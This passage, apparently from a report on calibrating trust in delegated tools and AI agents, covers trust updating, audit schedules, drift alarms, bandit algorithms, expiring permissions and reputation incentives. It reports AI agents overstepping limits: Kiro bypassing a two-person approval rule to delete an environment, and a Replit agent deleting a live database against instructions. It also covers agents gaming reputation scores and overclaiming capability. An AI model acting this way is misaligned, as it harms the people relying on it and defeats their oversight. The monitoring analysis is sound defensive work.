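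In Olsson's model, the delegator has a belief P that some claim is true and a probability distribution over x, the source's chance of reporting correctly. Let T be the average of x, which is her current trust. When the source reports that the claim is true, she updates both:

- new belief = TP/(TP + (1 − T)(1 − P));
- new weight on each x = old weight × (xP + (1 − x)(1 − P))/(TP + (1 − T)(1 − P)).

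When it reports that the claim is false, she swaps P and 1 − P in the formulas to get her new belief that the claim is false. Her trust therefore rises when it agrees with her belief and falls when it disagrees. This is sensible when she has good reason for the belief. For example, someone who insists that the Earth is flat seems less reliable afterwards.

The update goes wrong if the delegator's own knowledge is out of date. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that a supplier charges the right tax rate, but the rate changed last month. The agent knows the new rate and correctly flags each of the supplier's invoices. Her trust in the agent starts at 0.67, the mean of a distribution that weights each possible reliability x in proportion to x. Von Sydow and colleagues use this starting distribution in their simulations.

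| Correct warnings so far | Her false belief (Olsson's model) | Her trust in the agent (Olsson's model) | Her false belief (joint calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

After two warnings, her trust is below one half, so she thinks the agent is wrong more often than right. From then on, she takes each warning as evidence that the supplier's rate is correct. After four accurate warnings, she is as sure of her mistaken belief as she was at the start, and much less willing to listen to the agent.

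The error comes from storing belief and trust separately. They depend on each other, because the agent has been right every time if she is wrong about the tax rate, and wrong every time if she is right. The last column models the two jointly. The average probability of n warnings in a row is 2/(n + 2) if the supplier's rate is wrong and 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)) if it is right, so the warnings favour a wrong rate by n + 1 to 1. Her belief in the rate therefore falls slowly with each warning. This calculation still treats the warnings as separate evidence, which gives them too much weight if the agent is applying one rule to every invoice.

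Simulations of Olsson's model show similar lock-in. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents trying to learn whether a claim was true, which it always was. Some agents updated their trust in their sources, while others kept it fixed. When sources were right 66 per cent of the time, the communicating agents that updated their trust did better at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs the updating agents split into stable groups with opposite beliefs, each treating contrary reports as support for its own view. In earlier simulations of isolated agents, updating trust brought little benefit and sometimes made beliefs less accurate, though it helped somewhat when agents began with accurate background knowledge.

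A delegator who can't check a source's reports may therefore do better to keep her trust in it constant until she can check some of them. In these simulations, an agent with fixed trust learns slowly but eventually reaches the truth if its source is right more often than not.

A delegator without an answer key can sometimes check a source against other sources. Müller and colleagues group the reports about an event by how well they agree, take the largest group as the reference, and lower trust in sources that contradict it. A vehicle with an excellent reputation can then lose it quickly when its sensor fails, whereas a system based only on past experience would react slowly. The method assumes that most nearby sources are honest, so they add a few trusted hidden observers in case that is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the sources share a fault. For example, five copies of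 the same invoice agent may all apply an outdated tax rate and outvote the only source that has the new rate.

Even outcome-based updating depends on trusting whoever supplies the outcomes, as von Sydow and colleagues point out. If the accountant who checks the invoices tires and her verdicts become only 90 per cent accurate, an agent whose reliability remains 0.98 will appear to fall to 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10, or about 0.88. Every rule in this section would then lower the delegator's trust in the agent, even though only the accountant has become less reliable.

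## How often should a trusted tool be rechecked, reset or replaced?

Every rule for updating trust needs results that someone has checked, but trust gives people a reason to check less. Suppose the accountant checks one invoice in five while the agent is new, and one in fifty once it has earned the delegator's trust. At a reliability of 0.98, the agent makes 20 errors in the first 1,000 invoices, and the accountant finds about four of them. If reliability then falls to 0.80, the agent makes 200 errors in the next 1,000, but the accountant again finds about four, so a log of errors found looks the same in both periods. The delegator can see the decline only if she divides the errors found by the number of invoices checked, which gives 2 per cent and then 20 per cent.

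Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, treats trust as a way to reduce checking. In his model, the rate of checking rises with the square root of the amount by which the delegator's distrust exceeds the risk she is willing to accept. He bases the square root on an analogy with energy in physics, not on data. If her distrust is no greater than the accepted risk, she stops checking. She then gets no new results, so her distrust cannot rise again.

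Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe the fatal crash of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. The car drove under a lorry that was crossing the road. During the 37 minutes Autopilot had been on, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite 13 warnings. The account suggests that months of good results had led him to stop supervising Autopilot, not that Autopilot had got worse.

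### A simple audit interval

An *audit* compares the component's output with an independent answer. To find how often to audit, let c be the cost of an audit and T the number of uses between audits. Let r be the chance per use that reliability suddenly falls (earlier formulas used r for reliability itself), and L the extra loss on each use after a fall.

A fall occurs in any one interval with probability of about rT. On average it comes halfway through, so about T/2 uses go by before the next audit finds it. The expected loss per interval is therefore rT × T/2 × L. Dividing by T and adding the cost of the audit gives

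cost per use = c/T + rLT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

**T = √(2c/(rL))**.

Suppose a correct check earns £2 and an error costs £18, which gives the threshold of 0.90 used earlier. If an almost perfect agent's reliability drops to 0.80, the delegator loses an extra 0.20 × £20, or £4, per invoice. With c = £50, r = 1/1,000 and L = £4, she should audit about every 158 invoices, at a total cost of about £0.63 per invoice.

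The formula assumes that falls are sudden, equally likely at every use and permanent until someone acts. It also assumes that an audit always detects a fall, that a full repair follows at once, and that rT is small. Here rT is 0.16, and an exact calculation gives 167 invoices instead of 158.

Nobody is likely to know r precisely, but the interval depends on its square root, so errors in estimating r have a fairly small effect. If the delegator's estimate is four times too high or too low, her interval will be wrong by a factor of two and her costs will be 25 per cent above the minimum.

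A clean record justifies longer intervals between audits. If audits have found no fall in reliability over n uses, the rule of succession puts r at 1/(n + 2). The best interval is then about 158 uses after a record of 1,000, 500 after 10,000 and 1,580 after 100,000. So a record a hundred times as long justifies checking a tenth as often, but no record justifies stopping. But a component that wears out needs more frequent audits as it ages. If its hazard grows in proportion to its age, it needs them twice as often when it is four times as old.

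### How many outputs to check

An audit can miss a fall in reliability because even a poor agent gets most invoices right. If reliability has fallen to 0.80, the chance that 14 randomly chosen invoices are all correct is 0.8^14, or about 4 per cent. A delegator who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of missing this fall must therefore check at least 14 invoices. To detect a fall to 0.95 with the same confidence, she must check at least 59.

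But if a healthy agent's reliability is 0.98, 25 per cent of 14-invoice audits will contain at least one error. She could instead check 30 invoices and act only if three or more are wrong. She would then miss a fall in reliability to 0.80 about 4 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in about 2 per cent of audits.

It may also be cheaper to spread the checks out. Suppose the £50 buys 14 checks with no fixed cost, and a healthy agent makes no errors. After allowing for missed falls, the best schedule of 14-check audits costs about £0.66 per invoice. Checking one invoice in every 14 costs less, about £0.51, because some evidence arrives soon after a fall. If healthy agents make occasional errors, though, one failed check is only weak evidence of a fall, so the delegator needs a way to combine the results of several checks.

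### An alarm that adds up evidence

The statistician E. S. Page introduced such a method, the *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), in 1954. The delegator chooses a good and a bad level of reliability, such as 0.98 and 0.80, and scores each result by how much more likely it is at the bad level than at the good one. An error is ten times as likely at 0.80 as at 0.98, while a correct answer is 0.82 times as likely. Taking logarithms of these ratios and rescaling gives about +11 points for an error and −1 for a correct answer. She keeps a running total, never lets it go below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

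The last section considered a record with errors on invoices 25, 75 and 125, and then on every fifth invoice from 153 onward. With a threshold of 20, the total changes as follows.

| Invoice | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Wrong | 11 |
| 136 | Right | 0 |
| 153 | Wrong | 11 |
| 157 | Right | 7 |
| 158 | Wrong | 18 |
| 162 | Right | 14 |
| 163 | Wrong | 25: alarm |

Eleven correct answers cancel an isolated error, but errors close together add up. The total can't go below zero, so a good period, such as the agent's first 150 invoices, doesn't delay the alarm.

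A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay.

| Threshold | Average checks before a false alarm, at 0.98 | Average checks before the alarm after a drop to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 300 | 10 |
| 20 | 760 | 13 |
| 30 | 7,500 | 21 |

These figures count checked invoices. If the accountant checks one in ten, a delay of 13 checks lasts about 130 invoices, so someone who checks less should react to weaker evidence. Suppose there is one fall per 1,000 invoices and an extra loss of £3.60 on each invoice afterwards. A delegator who checks everything should prefer a threshold of 30 to one of 20 if a false alarm costs her more than about £23. If she checks one in ten, she should prefer 30 only if a false alarm costs more than about £2,300.

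The CUSUM works best for the size of drop it was designed to detect. With these scores, the total tends to climb only when reliability is below 11/12, or about 0.92. A slow decline from 0.98 to 0.94 would cause few alarms, so a delegator who wants to detect it needs scores based on a smaller drop.

### Tests that allow constant monitoring

A delegator may not know the good and bad levels in advance. She could run an ordinary significance test every week, but each test brings another chance of a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this problem with a standard confidence bound designed to be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The bound met that target when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. When they recalculated it as data arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in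 more than 10 per cent of runs.

Their remedy uses a bound wide enough to hold at every moment at once. The delegator calculates an upper bound on the component's original error rate and adds the increase she will tolerate. She then keeps updating a lower bound on its error rate in use, and raises an alarm if this lower bound exceeds that total. If the error rate never rises by more than she tolerates, her chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most δ, which she chooses, no matter how often she checks or when she stops.

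When reliability may drift, however, a long good record delays the alarm, because the method tracks the average error rate since the component entered service. Suppose the agent makes errors on 2 per cent of its first 1,000 invoices and 20 per cent of later ones, and the delegator tolerates a rise of five percentage points. The overall average passes 7 per cent only after another 385 invoices, even before allowing for uncertainty. If the error rate rose after 10,000 invoices instead, it would take about 3,850 more.

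Podkopaev and Ramdas describe avoiding this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. The newest tests don't count old successes. The drawback is that false alarms will eventually happen. By a result Lorden proved in 1971, the average wait for one is at least 1/δ, so tests with δ = 0.01 would run for an average of at least 100 checks before a false alarm.

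#### Stretching a few checked answers

These tests need correct answers, which are often expensive to get. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few correct answers with many judgements by another model. Suppose that model marks 12 per cent of a large batch of invoices as wrong. On a small sample that the accountant has also checked, the model marks 10 per cent as wrong and she marks 14 per cent. The method adds the four-point difference to the model's 12 per cent and estimates an error rate of 16 per cent. If the model judges poorly, the estimate is noisier but not biased.

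In the main tests, each step supplied one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones. When noise was gradually added to images, the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 760, and the method using only checked answers did so at about step 800. In a test on a language model that faced harder questions from step 200, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The extra judgements therefore cut 30 or 40 steps from a delay of 200 or more. A delegator who needs a fast alarm would probably gain more by testing for recent changes than by adding a judge.

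She should also be careful about using a copy of the agent as its only checker. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one agent hand its work to another in 18,000 simulated missions. When both ran on the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which either failed. Bad work passed from the first agent to the second may explain some of this, but their failures were less closely linked when they ran on different models. Using models from different companies brought no clear further benefit. The agents shared a task rather than auditing each other, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence of how many errors a copy would miss.

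### Signals that need no answer key

A delegator can also monitor how the agent behaves without knowing whether its answers are right. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a drift score with two parts. The first, with a default weight of 0.6, is the weighted share of rules the agent breaks. The second, with a weight of 0.4, compares the agent's recent mix of actions with the mix in a session known to be good, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common.

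Suppose the invoice agent normally spends 50 per cent of its actions looking up suppliers, 30 per cent reading the tax table and 20 per cent approving payments. If these shares change to 60, 10 and 30 per cent, the share spent reading the tax table has fallen by two-thirds, but the divergence is only about 0.05, which adds 0.02 to the drift score. A delegator who knows which action matters would do better to count it directly. The log analysis of Claude Code, for example, tracked the number of files read before each edit.

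Such a signal misses an agent that performs its usual actions but gets wrong results, for example because the tax table is out of date. It also misses a change in the order of actions. An agent that approves a payment and then reads the tax table has the same mix of actions as one that reads the table first. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of its research on agent reliability, reports that agents vary more from run to run in the order of their actions than in the types of action they choose.

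Visible change can also be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, and only shifting the digit's position consistently hurt the classifier's performance, even though that change arguably looked the least harmful to a human. An alarm triggered by any change in the images would also have gone off for the other distortions.

Some methods try to estimate the errors themselves without labelled answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to detect only harmful changes while controlling false alarms. According to Zhang and colleagues, such methods depend on hard-to-verify assumptions about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In their image test, another label-free method never raised an alarm during the period studied. An alarm from a label-free method is therefore a good reason to audit sooner, but the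 lack of an alarm isn't a reason to skip an audit.

### Choosing among several tools

A delegator with several tools must choose one each time and learns only about the one she picks. Mathematicians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. They measure a strategy by its *regret*, the gap between its total reward and that of the best possible sequence of choices.

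In a *rotting bandit*, the tools get worse. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies the case where a tool loses value with each use but not while idle. If the delegator knew each tool's future performance, she would do best by always picking the tool that would perform best on its next use. Since she doesn't, the paper's algorithm tries every tool a set number of times, then compares their average performance over a fixed number of recent uses.

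One of their simulations had 30,000 rounds and two tools. The first always earned 0.5 on average. The second earned 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 afterwards. The algorithm beat three standard ones in all 100 runs. Recent results matter here because a delegator who averaged the second tool's whole record would need 37,500 results of 0.4 before the average fell below 0.5, so she would never switch back to the first tool within the 30,000 rounds.

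Levine and colleagues proved that regret for K tools over T rounds grows no faster than K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018) reduced this bound to √(KT) in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*. With 100 times as many rounds, the first bound grows about 22-fold and the second tenfold. The second is nearly the best possible rate even for tools that never decay.

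Their algorithm compares the tools on their latest result, then on their last two, their last three and so on. At each stage it drops any tool that is further behind than chance could explain, and at the end it picks the least-used tool left. It uses short windows to catch recent declines and long ones to detect small differences. Because the method assumes that tools never improve, a tool's old average can only overstate its current quality, so a tool that looks bad even on its old results doesn't need retesting. This reasoning fails if a supplier may have fixed a rejected tool.

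#### Decay by use and decay by time

Tools can decay through use or simply with time, as a fraud filter does when criminals change their methods. In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) give a method that has nearly the best possible regret for either kind of decay, even when the kind isn't known in advance. But they prove that no method can do well in every case when one tool decays by use and another by time.

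An example with 100 tasks reproduces their bounds. Tool A earns 1 per task but may stop working after 50 uses. Tool B earns 0.5 per task through task 50 and nothing afterwards. If A will fail, the best plan is to use B for the first 50 tasks and A for the rest, which earns 75, while always picking whichever tool currently earns more yields only 50. If A won't fail, using it throughout earns 100 and starting with B earns 75.

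The delegator can't tell from the first 50 tasks which case holds. If she uses B for x of them, she loses 25 − x/2 in the first case and x/2 in the second. She minimizes her worst-case loss by choosing x = 25, but she then loses 12.5 in either case, or one-eighth of the total number of tasks. That fraction stays the same however many tasks there are, so experience doesn't solve the problem, and she needs outside knowledge of how A decays.

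All these results assume that she sees how well each use turned out. If she has to pay for that information, she also needs an audit schedule.

### Reset, recalibrate or replace

A cheap reset can reduce the need for audits. If restarting the agent costs £5 and fully repairs it, the delegator can restart it on a schedule without checking whether it needs it. The interval formula still applies, with the restart cost in place of the audit cost. It gives a restart every 50 invoices at a total cost of £0.20 per invoice, compared with £0.63 for audits. But restarting won't fix every fault, such as an out-of-date tax table, and it does harm if the component is most likely to fail when new, so the delegator still needs occasional audits.

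*Recalibration* keeps the component but adjusts how people read its output. An engineer who finds that a gauge reads two degrees high, for example, can subtract two. A model's output can be adjusted in a similar way. Suppose a fraud filter gives an invoice a 10 per cent probability of being false when 1 per cent of invoices are false. If the share rises to 5 per cent and false invoices look the same as before, Bayes's theorem raises that probability to 37 per cent, with no retraining. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that such assumptions are often unrealistic. In medicine, for instance, both the frequency of a disease and its symptoms can change. If fraudsters have changed what their invoices look like, the corrected figure will also be wrong.

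Replacing or retraining a tool is usually the most expensive choice, and it has to pay for itself before reliability next declines. If retraining costs £1,000 and raises reliability from 0.90 to 0.97, it gains £1.40 per invoice and breaks even after about 714 invoices, so it is a poor investment if conditions change every 500 invoices.

*Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) analyses the case where the supply of new tools is endless but someone still has to find the good ones. If each use can reduce a tool's reward by 0.001, the analysis allows for an average of 19 unsuitable candidates before each suitable one over a long run. Decay stops mattering only when it is very slow, around one-millionth per use over 10,000 uses. A replacement also arrives with little or no record, so the delegator should return to frequent audits.

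### Permissions that should expire

A permission reflects how much someone trusted a tool or agent when they granted it. If they later decide that an agent is less reliable than they thought but leave its access to a bank account in place, the agent can still do as much damage as before.

Wang and colleagues examined 695 reported incidents involving AI agents from two public databases. In 44 of them, a permission or decision given for one purpose had carried over to others. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, kept returning content from more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because the stored copies had no expiry.

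In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a bug to Kiro, a coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt the environment, and a service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. A rule that agents can't inherit a person's access would have helped, but an expiry date alone might not have, because the permission had passed to a new holder.

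The 44 cases show that the problem occurs in widely used products, but not how common it is, because the databases contain only publicly reported failures.

The delegator can make each permission expire when the next audit is due. For instance, the invoice agent might be allowed to pay 158 invoices after each successful audit, and after that only to propose payments. The limit should be measured in uses or in time, depending on which one the agent's reliability declines with, so a fraud filter's permission would expire after a set number of days. Permission should also end when the supplier changes the model. If everyone forgets the next audit, the agent then loses authority automatically instead of continuing to work unchecked.

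The software that controls access has to enforce the limit, because an agent may not follow instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite being explicitly told to change nothing. They also warn that people can start approving requests without checking them, so a renewal should require a recent audit result as well as a signature.

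## What if the agent chooses when to become unreliable?

A seller may start to cheat because a buyer has stopped checking, whereas a pressure gauge doesn't drift faster when an engineer stops checking it. In the cases so far, the delegator's trust affected only how soon she noticed a decline. Even the malware writers who learned to get past a detector left the detector itself unchanged. But if the component, or the company behind it, can gain by choosing when to fail, her trust can cause the decline.

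An agent that chooses when to become unreliable undermines forecasts based on its record. Laplace's rule, the forgetting factor and the random walk all assume that the chance of failure doesn't depend on what the delegator does with the forecast. After 1,000 honest sales, Laplace's rule puts the chance that a seller's next sale will be honest at 0.999. If a buyer places a much larger order because of that estimate, the chance that the seller cheats on it could be 100%.

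### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a seller earns g on each honest sale (here an amount of money, not the forgetting factor). On today's sale he also has a one-off chance to cheat and take G instead. The buyer discovers a cheat with probability q and then never returns. Let δ, a number below 1, be the value to him today of a pound earned on the next sale, allowing for delay and for the chance that trade ends anyway. Future honest trade is then worth δg + δ²g + …, or δg/(1 − δ), and cheating pays when

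**G − g > q × δg/(1 − δ)**.

With g = £2, δ = 0.99 and q = 0.5, future trade is worth £198. Cheating loses half of that on average, so it pays only if G is more than £101. The table changes one condition at a time.

| Situation | Cheating pays if G is more than |
|---|---|
| Trade continues indefinitely | £101 |
| 100 more sales after this one | £65 |
| 10 more sales after this one | £11 |
| Last sale | £2 |
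| Buyer discovers one cheat in five | £42 |
| Buyer discovers one cheat in fifty | £6 |

A buyer's short memory has the same effect as an approaching end. If the buyer stays away for ten sales and then returns, the seller risks losing only those ten, and the limit is again £11.

A larger order raises the gain from cheating without raising the value of later trade. Suppose cheating on an ordinary sale brings the seller £12 instead of £2. On an order ten times as large, it brings £120 instead of £20, so the seller gains an extra £100 against an expected loss of £99.

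If checks are the only way to discover cheating, the last two rows match the accountant's checking rates before and after the invoice agent earned trust. A seller who can make £20 by cheating would stay honest at the first rate and cheat at the second, however long his record. Regular audits have a similar weakness, because a seller who knows that the next audit is 158 invoices away can cheat just after the last one.

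If the chance to cheat recurs and both sides know which sale is the last, honest trade can break down entirely. The buyer expects to be cheated on the last sale and refuses to buy, which makes the sale before it the last, and so on back to the first. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that a small chance that the seller is the kind who always behaves well can prevent this if the series of sales is long enough, because other sellers then gain by imitating that kind.

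*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this conflict for AI agents that sell services. A better score and more evidence behind it each bring an agent more business, which gives its operator more future income to lose but also more to steal now. The temptation to cheat grows with reputation if each improvement adds more to the possible theft than to the value of staying honest. The most trusted agents won't necessarily cheat, because a growing temptation may still be too small to act on. Identity also matters in the model, because an operator who has to start again from nothing loses more than one who keeps part of the old record. But having to start again is a weak threat if a new identity is cheap and a new reputation is quick to build.

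### Less effort once there is little left to prove

Reliability can also fall without any cheating. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied a manager whose ability is at first unknown to everyone, including the manager. Output is the sum of ability, effort and chance. Employers pay each period's wage in advance, based on the output they expect. Effort today therefore can't raise today's wage, but higher output can raise the employers' estimate of the manager's ability and so all later wages. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge ability, but the manager still has to work because lower output would look like lower ability.

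Let hₛ be the precision of the employers' belief about ability in period s (one divided by its variance), k the precision of a single period's output, and β the weight the manager gives to next period's income. The benefit of a little more effort in period t is

Σ β^(s − t) × k/hₛ, summed over all later periods s.

Each result makes the belief more precise, so new results change it less and effort earns less. With β = 0.9, an initial belief as precise as one period's output, and a cost of effort equal to half its square, effort is 1.56 in the first period, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.08 in the hundredth. These figures sum the discounted returns to effort as Heinsalu (2018) does in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, starting one period later than the original paper. Heinsalu finds that this change leaves the results qualitatively the same.

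If ability keeps changing, employers never become certain of it, and effort settles at a positive level. The benefit of effort is β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ), where μ is the weight employers keep on their old estimate, much like a forgetting factor. In the same example, effort is 0.15 if μ is 0.98 and 0.47 if μ is 0.90. Drift in ability makes forecasting harder, but in this model it also keeps the manager working.

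A language model with fixed parameters has no incentive to protect its reputation, but its supplier does. Once customers have made up their minds about a product, another month of testing may do little for its sales.

Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, add a market in which reputations are bought and sold. Competent firms can choose high or low effort, while inept firms can only exert low effort. Customers see noisy signs of effort, so competent firms work hard to distinguish themselves. Occasionally a firm leaves, and prospective owners compete to buy its reputation. Competent buyers are most likely to choose an average reputation, which they hope to improve. Inept buyers do better with either a low reputation or a high one that they can use up.

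The best names may therefore attract the owners least able to live up to them. A delegator who learns that a supplier has been sold should treat the sale like an announced update and run the checks, even if the supplier's record is excellent.

### Why some reputations can't last

In an example that several of these economists use, a firm earns 2 if it works hard for a customer who trusts it and 3 if it cuts corners. If the customer doesn't trust it and it makes no effort, it earns 1. Suppose customers think there is a small chance that the firm is committed to always working hard. An ordinary firm without that commitment can then earn close to 2 on average, measured from the start, by building a reputation for hard work, provided it is patient enough.

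Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that such a reputation is temporary. If the firm is ordinary, customers' belief that it might be committed falls to zero in the long run, with probability one. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Any result can follow any action, so one bad result never proves that the firm cut corners.
- Over a long record, the frequency of good and bad results reveals how the firm behaves.
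- Customers have a single best response to a committed firm, and an ordinary firm facing that response would gain in the short run by departing from the committed behaviour.

The basic model also assumes that the firm's type is fixed at the start, every customer sees the full public record, and each customer buys only once.

The proof is by contradiction. If customers stayed unsure forever about which type of firm they faced, both types' results would have to look alike, so customers would have to expect the same behaviour from both. They would then treat the firm as committed, and an ordinary firm would take advantage by cutting corners, which contradicts the expectation that both types behave the same.

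Suppose hard work gives a good result 98 per cent of the time and low effort 80 per cent, and customers expect an ordinary firm to cut corners on one job in ten. An ordinary firm then has an error rate of 3.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a committed firm, which always works hard. If customers are 99.99 per cent sure that a firm is committed, one error lowers that only to 99.98 per cent, so a single lapse barely affects its reputation. But if the firm keeps cutting corners on one job in ten, after about 1,400 jobs customers will think it only as likely as not that the firm is committed.

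The theorem doesn't specify how long the loss takes or imply that good conduct ends, because customers may still reward good results and withdraw their trust after bad ones. With the same 98 and 80 per cent, a patient firm can earn up to 1.89 even when everyone knows it is ordinary, according to a formula that Cripps and colleagues give for this example. Without trust it earns 1. So even after the delegator loses her reason to think the firm is incapable of cheating, she may still have a reason to expect it not to cheat.

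#### Short records and new players

If customers could observe effort directly, a single lapse would expose the firm, and a reputation could be permanent. Cripps and colleagues suggest that without that visibility, lasting reputations need something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty, such as changes in managers' ability or in the firm's ownership.

Limited records can renew it too. In *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014), new customers see only the last few periods of a seller's conduct. Trust in an opportunistic seller grows gradually even though the customers dealing with him know he is opportunistic. They can profit from this "reputation bubble" at the expense of later customers who don't know. This is plausibly because a seller whose past cheating is still on record has an incentive to behave until it drops off, so customers can safely deal with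 him in the meantime. An earlier version, *Limited Records and Reputation* (2009), puts a lower bound on the seller's equilibrium payoff at every moment of the game, not just at the beginning.

A sliding window of the last fifty results is useful for an honest component whose reliability drifts, but it lets a dishonest agent clear its record by behaving well for fifty results. The delegator can estimate ability from recent results but keep proven misconduct on file for much longer.

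### Gaming a reputation score

A seller who knows how a buyer scores him can alternate between good and bad conduct. Security researchers call this an *on-off attack*. Under the fading rule described earlier, with a forgetting factor of 0.98 and a threshold of 0.90, he can cheat on every fourteenth sale indefinitely without his score falling below the threshold.

Since 93 per cent of his sales are honest, buyers lose little if every sale matters equally. But he chooses which one to spoil. If the thirteen honest sales are worth £10 each and the fourteenth is worth £1,000, he has delivered only 12 per cent of the value buyers paid for. This is *stake imbalance*, in which an agent uses a record built on small tasks to win a large one.

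**Weighting by stakes** counts each result in proportion to its value, so this seller's score falls to about 0.12. But this happens only after he has taken the money, so the buyer also needs to limit the size of each order. In the earlier example, a limit of nine times an ordinary sale is safe, but ten times is not. Weighting also makes an honest component's score depend heavily on a few results. With this mix of orders, an estimate from 140 weighted results is only about as steady as one from 13 equally weighted results. A component that makes random errors 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of failing on at least one of the ten large orders, and each of those failures lowers its score by about 0.09.

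**Slower recovery after failure** penalizes alternating conduct more heavily. Suppose good results fade by a factor of 0.98 per sale but bad ones by only 0.995. The alternating seller's average score falls to about 0.76. An honest component with a reliability of 0.98 scores about 0.91 and just passes. One with a reliability of 0.97 scores about 0.88, so the delegator rejects it even though its reliability is well above her threshold.

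Excluding a seller permanently after one failure is harsher still, and it can encourage cheating. Suppose 2 per cent of honest sales go wrong and the buyer treats these like discovered cheats. An honest seller can then expect to lose the buyer's business before long, so he has less future trade to protect. With the other figures unchanged, cheating pays once G is more than £34, instead of £101.

**Audits independent of the record** remove the link between high trust and low scrutiny. The delegator checks jobs at random, at a rate that doesn't fall as the score rises. To deter a cheat worth £50 in the earlier example, she has to check 24 per cent of sales. At the last section's price of about £3.60 a check, that costs her £0.87 per sale, however honest the seller is. No audit rate deters a cheat worth more than £200, because even a seller who is sure to be caught loses only £198 of future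 trade. For a cheat that large, she would need to limit the order or add a penalty.

One such penalty is a deposit that the agent's operator forfeits after misconduct. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, a large enough deposit removes the immediate gain from cheating. Suppose a cheat could take half the money an agent handles, an honest agent earns a 5 per cent fee, and tying up a deposit costs 2 per cent of its value. If we ignore the cost of good work and of starting again, the deposit has to be about 46 per cent of the money handled. A smaller one may be enough for an operator who values future trade. The full deposit would cost an honest operator nearly a fifth of its fees, and the operator could also forfeit it for an agent's innocent mistakes if the rules treat them as misconduct.

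### A market for lemons among AI agents

Agents increasingly find and hire other agents through shared protocols such as Agent2Agent. An agent's listing describes its skills and how to call them, but not how often it succeeds. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares this with George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") offer a price based on average quality, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls. Similarly, if any agent can claim the same skill for free, a provider gains nothing by paying to make its own agent reliable.

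Mittal proposes a layer of software above the existing protocols, with three parts:

- Each listing gives a measured reliability, the evidence for it, the model version and an expiry date. For example, it might claim 0.91 on a named test, with lower accuracy on long documents, for version 3.2 and the next thirty days.
- Callers test agents on tasks with known answers, or rely on signed test results that others can reproduce.
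- A shared log records later outcomes. When a provider changes the underlying model, earlier evidence expires and the agent has to be tested again.

Providers stop overclaiming when they lose more by keeping up a false claim than they gain from it. The tests must also put a small enough burden on reliable providers that they will accept them.

According to the paper, nobody has yet tested the proposal on a working network. The paper reports only a simulation with invented figures and no language models. Unreliable providers succeeded 55 per cent of the time and reliable ones 92 per cent. Without the extra layer, average reliability fell to about 55 per cent within a few rounds. With it, and with the cost of a false claim set at 1.5 times the gain, reliability stayed near 92 per cent. Overclaiming collapsed once the cost exceeded the gain, as the mathematics requires. The simulation therefore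 checks the theory's logic, but not whether real tests can raise the cost of a false claim above the gain.

A real trial could borrow from *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which has language-model agents act as four experts and four customers. In one version customers can recognise an expert who treated them badly, and in another they can't.

The theory also assumes that providers know how reliable their agents are, but Mittal argues that many false claims are honest mistakes by models that misjudge their own ability. A penalty won't deter a provider who believes such a claim, though testing can still expose it as false.

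Expiry after a model change would have helped with the silent updates described earlier, but only if the provider had reported the change or a test had detected it. A dishonest provider has a strong incentive to keep the old version number. Expiry could also help a provider with a bad record if its failures expired along with its successes, since it could issue a trivial update to clear that record. A safer rule would discount old successes after an update and keep old failures until new tests show that the provider has fixed their cause. An honest provider that has repaired a fault would have to pay for those tests before callers trusted it again.

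## Do people and AI systems notice when a trusted tool gets worse?

People usually lower their trust in a tool soon after they see it make an error. They seem much worse at noticing a slow decline, especially when nobody tells them which answers were wrong. For AI agents, the most detailed evidence comes from a single game. Most of the models tested in it learned to check reliable teammates less, and checked more again after a failure.

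### How trust moves after each result

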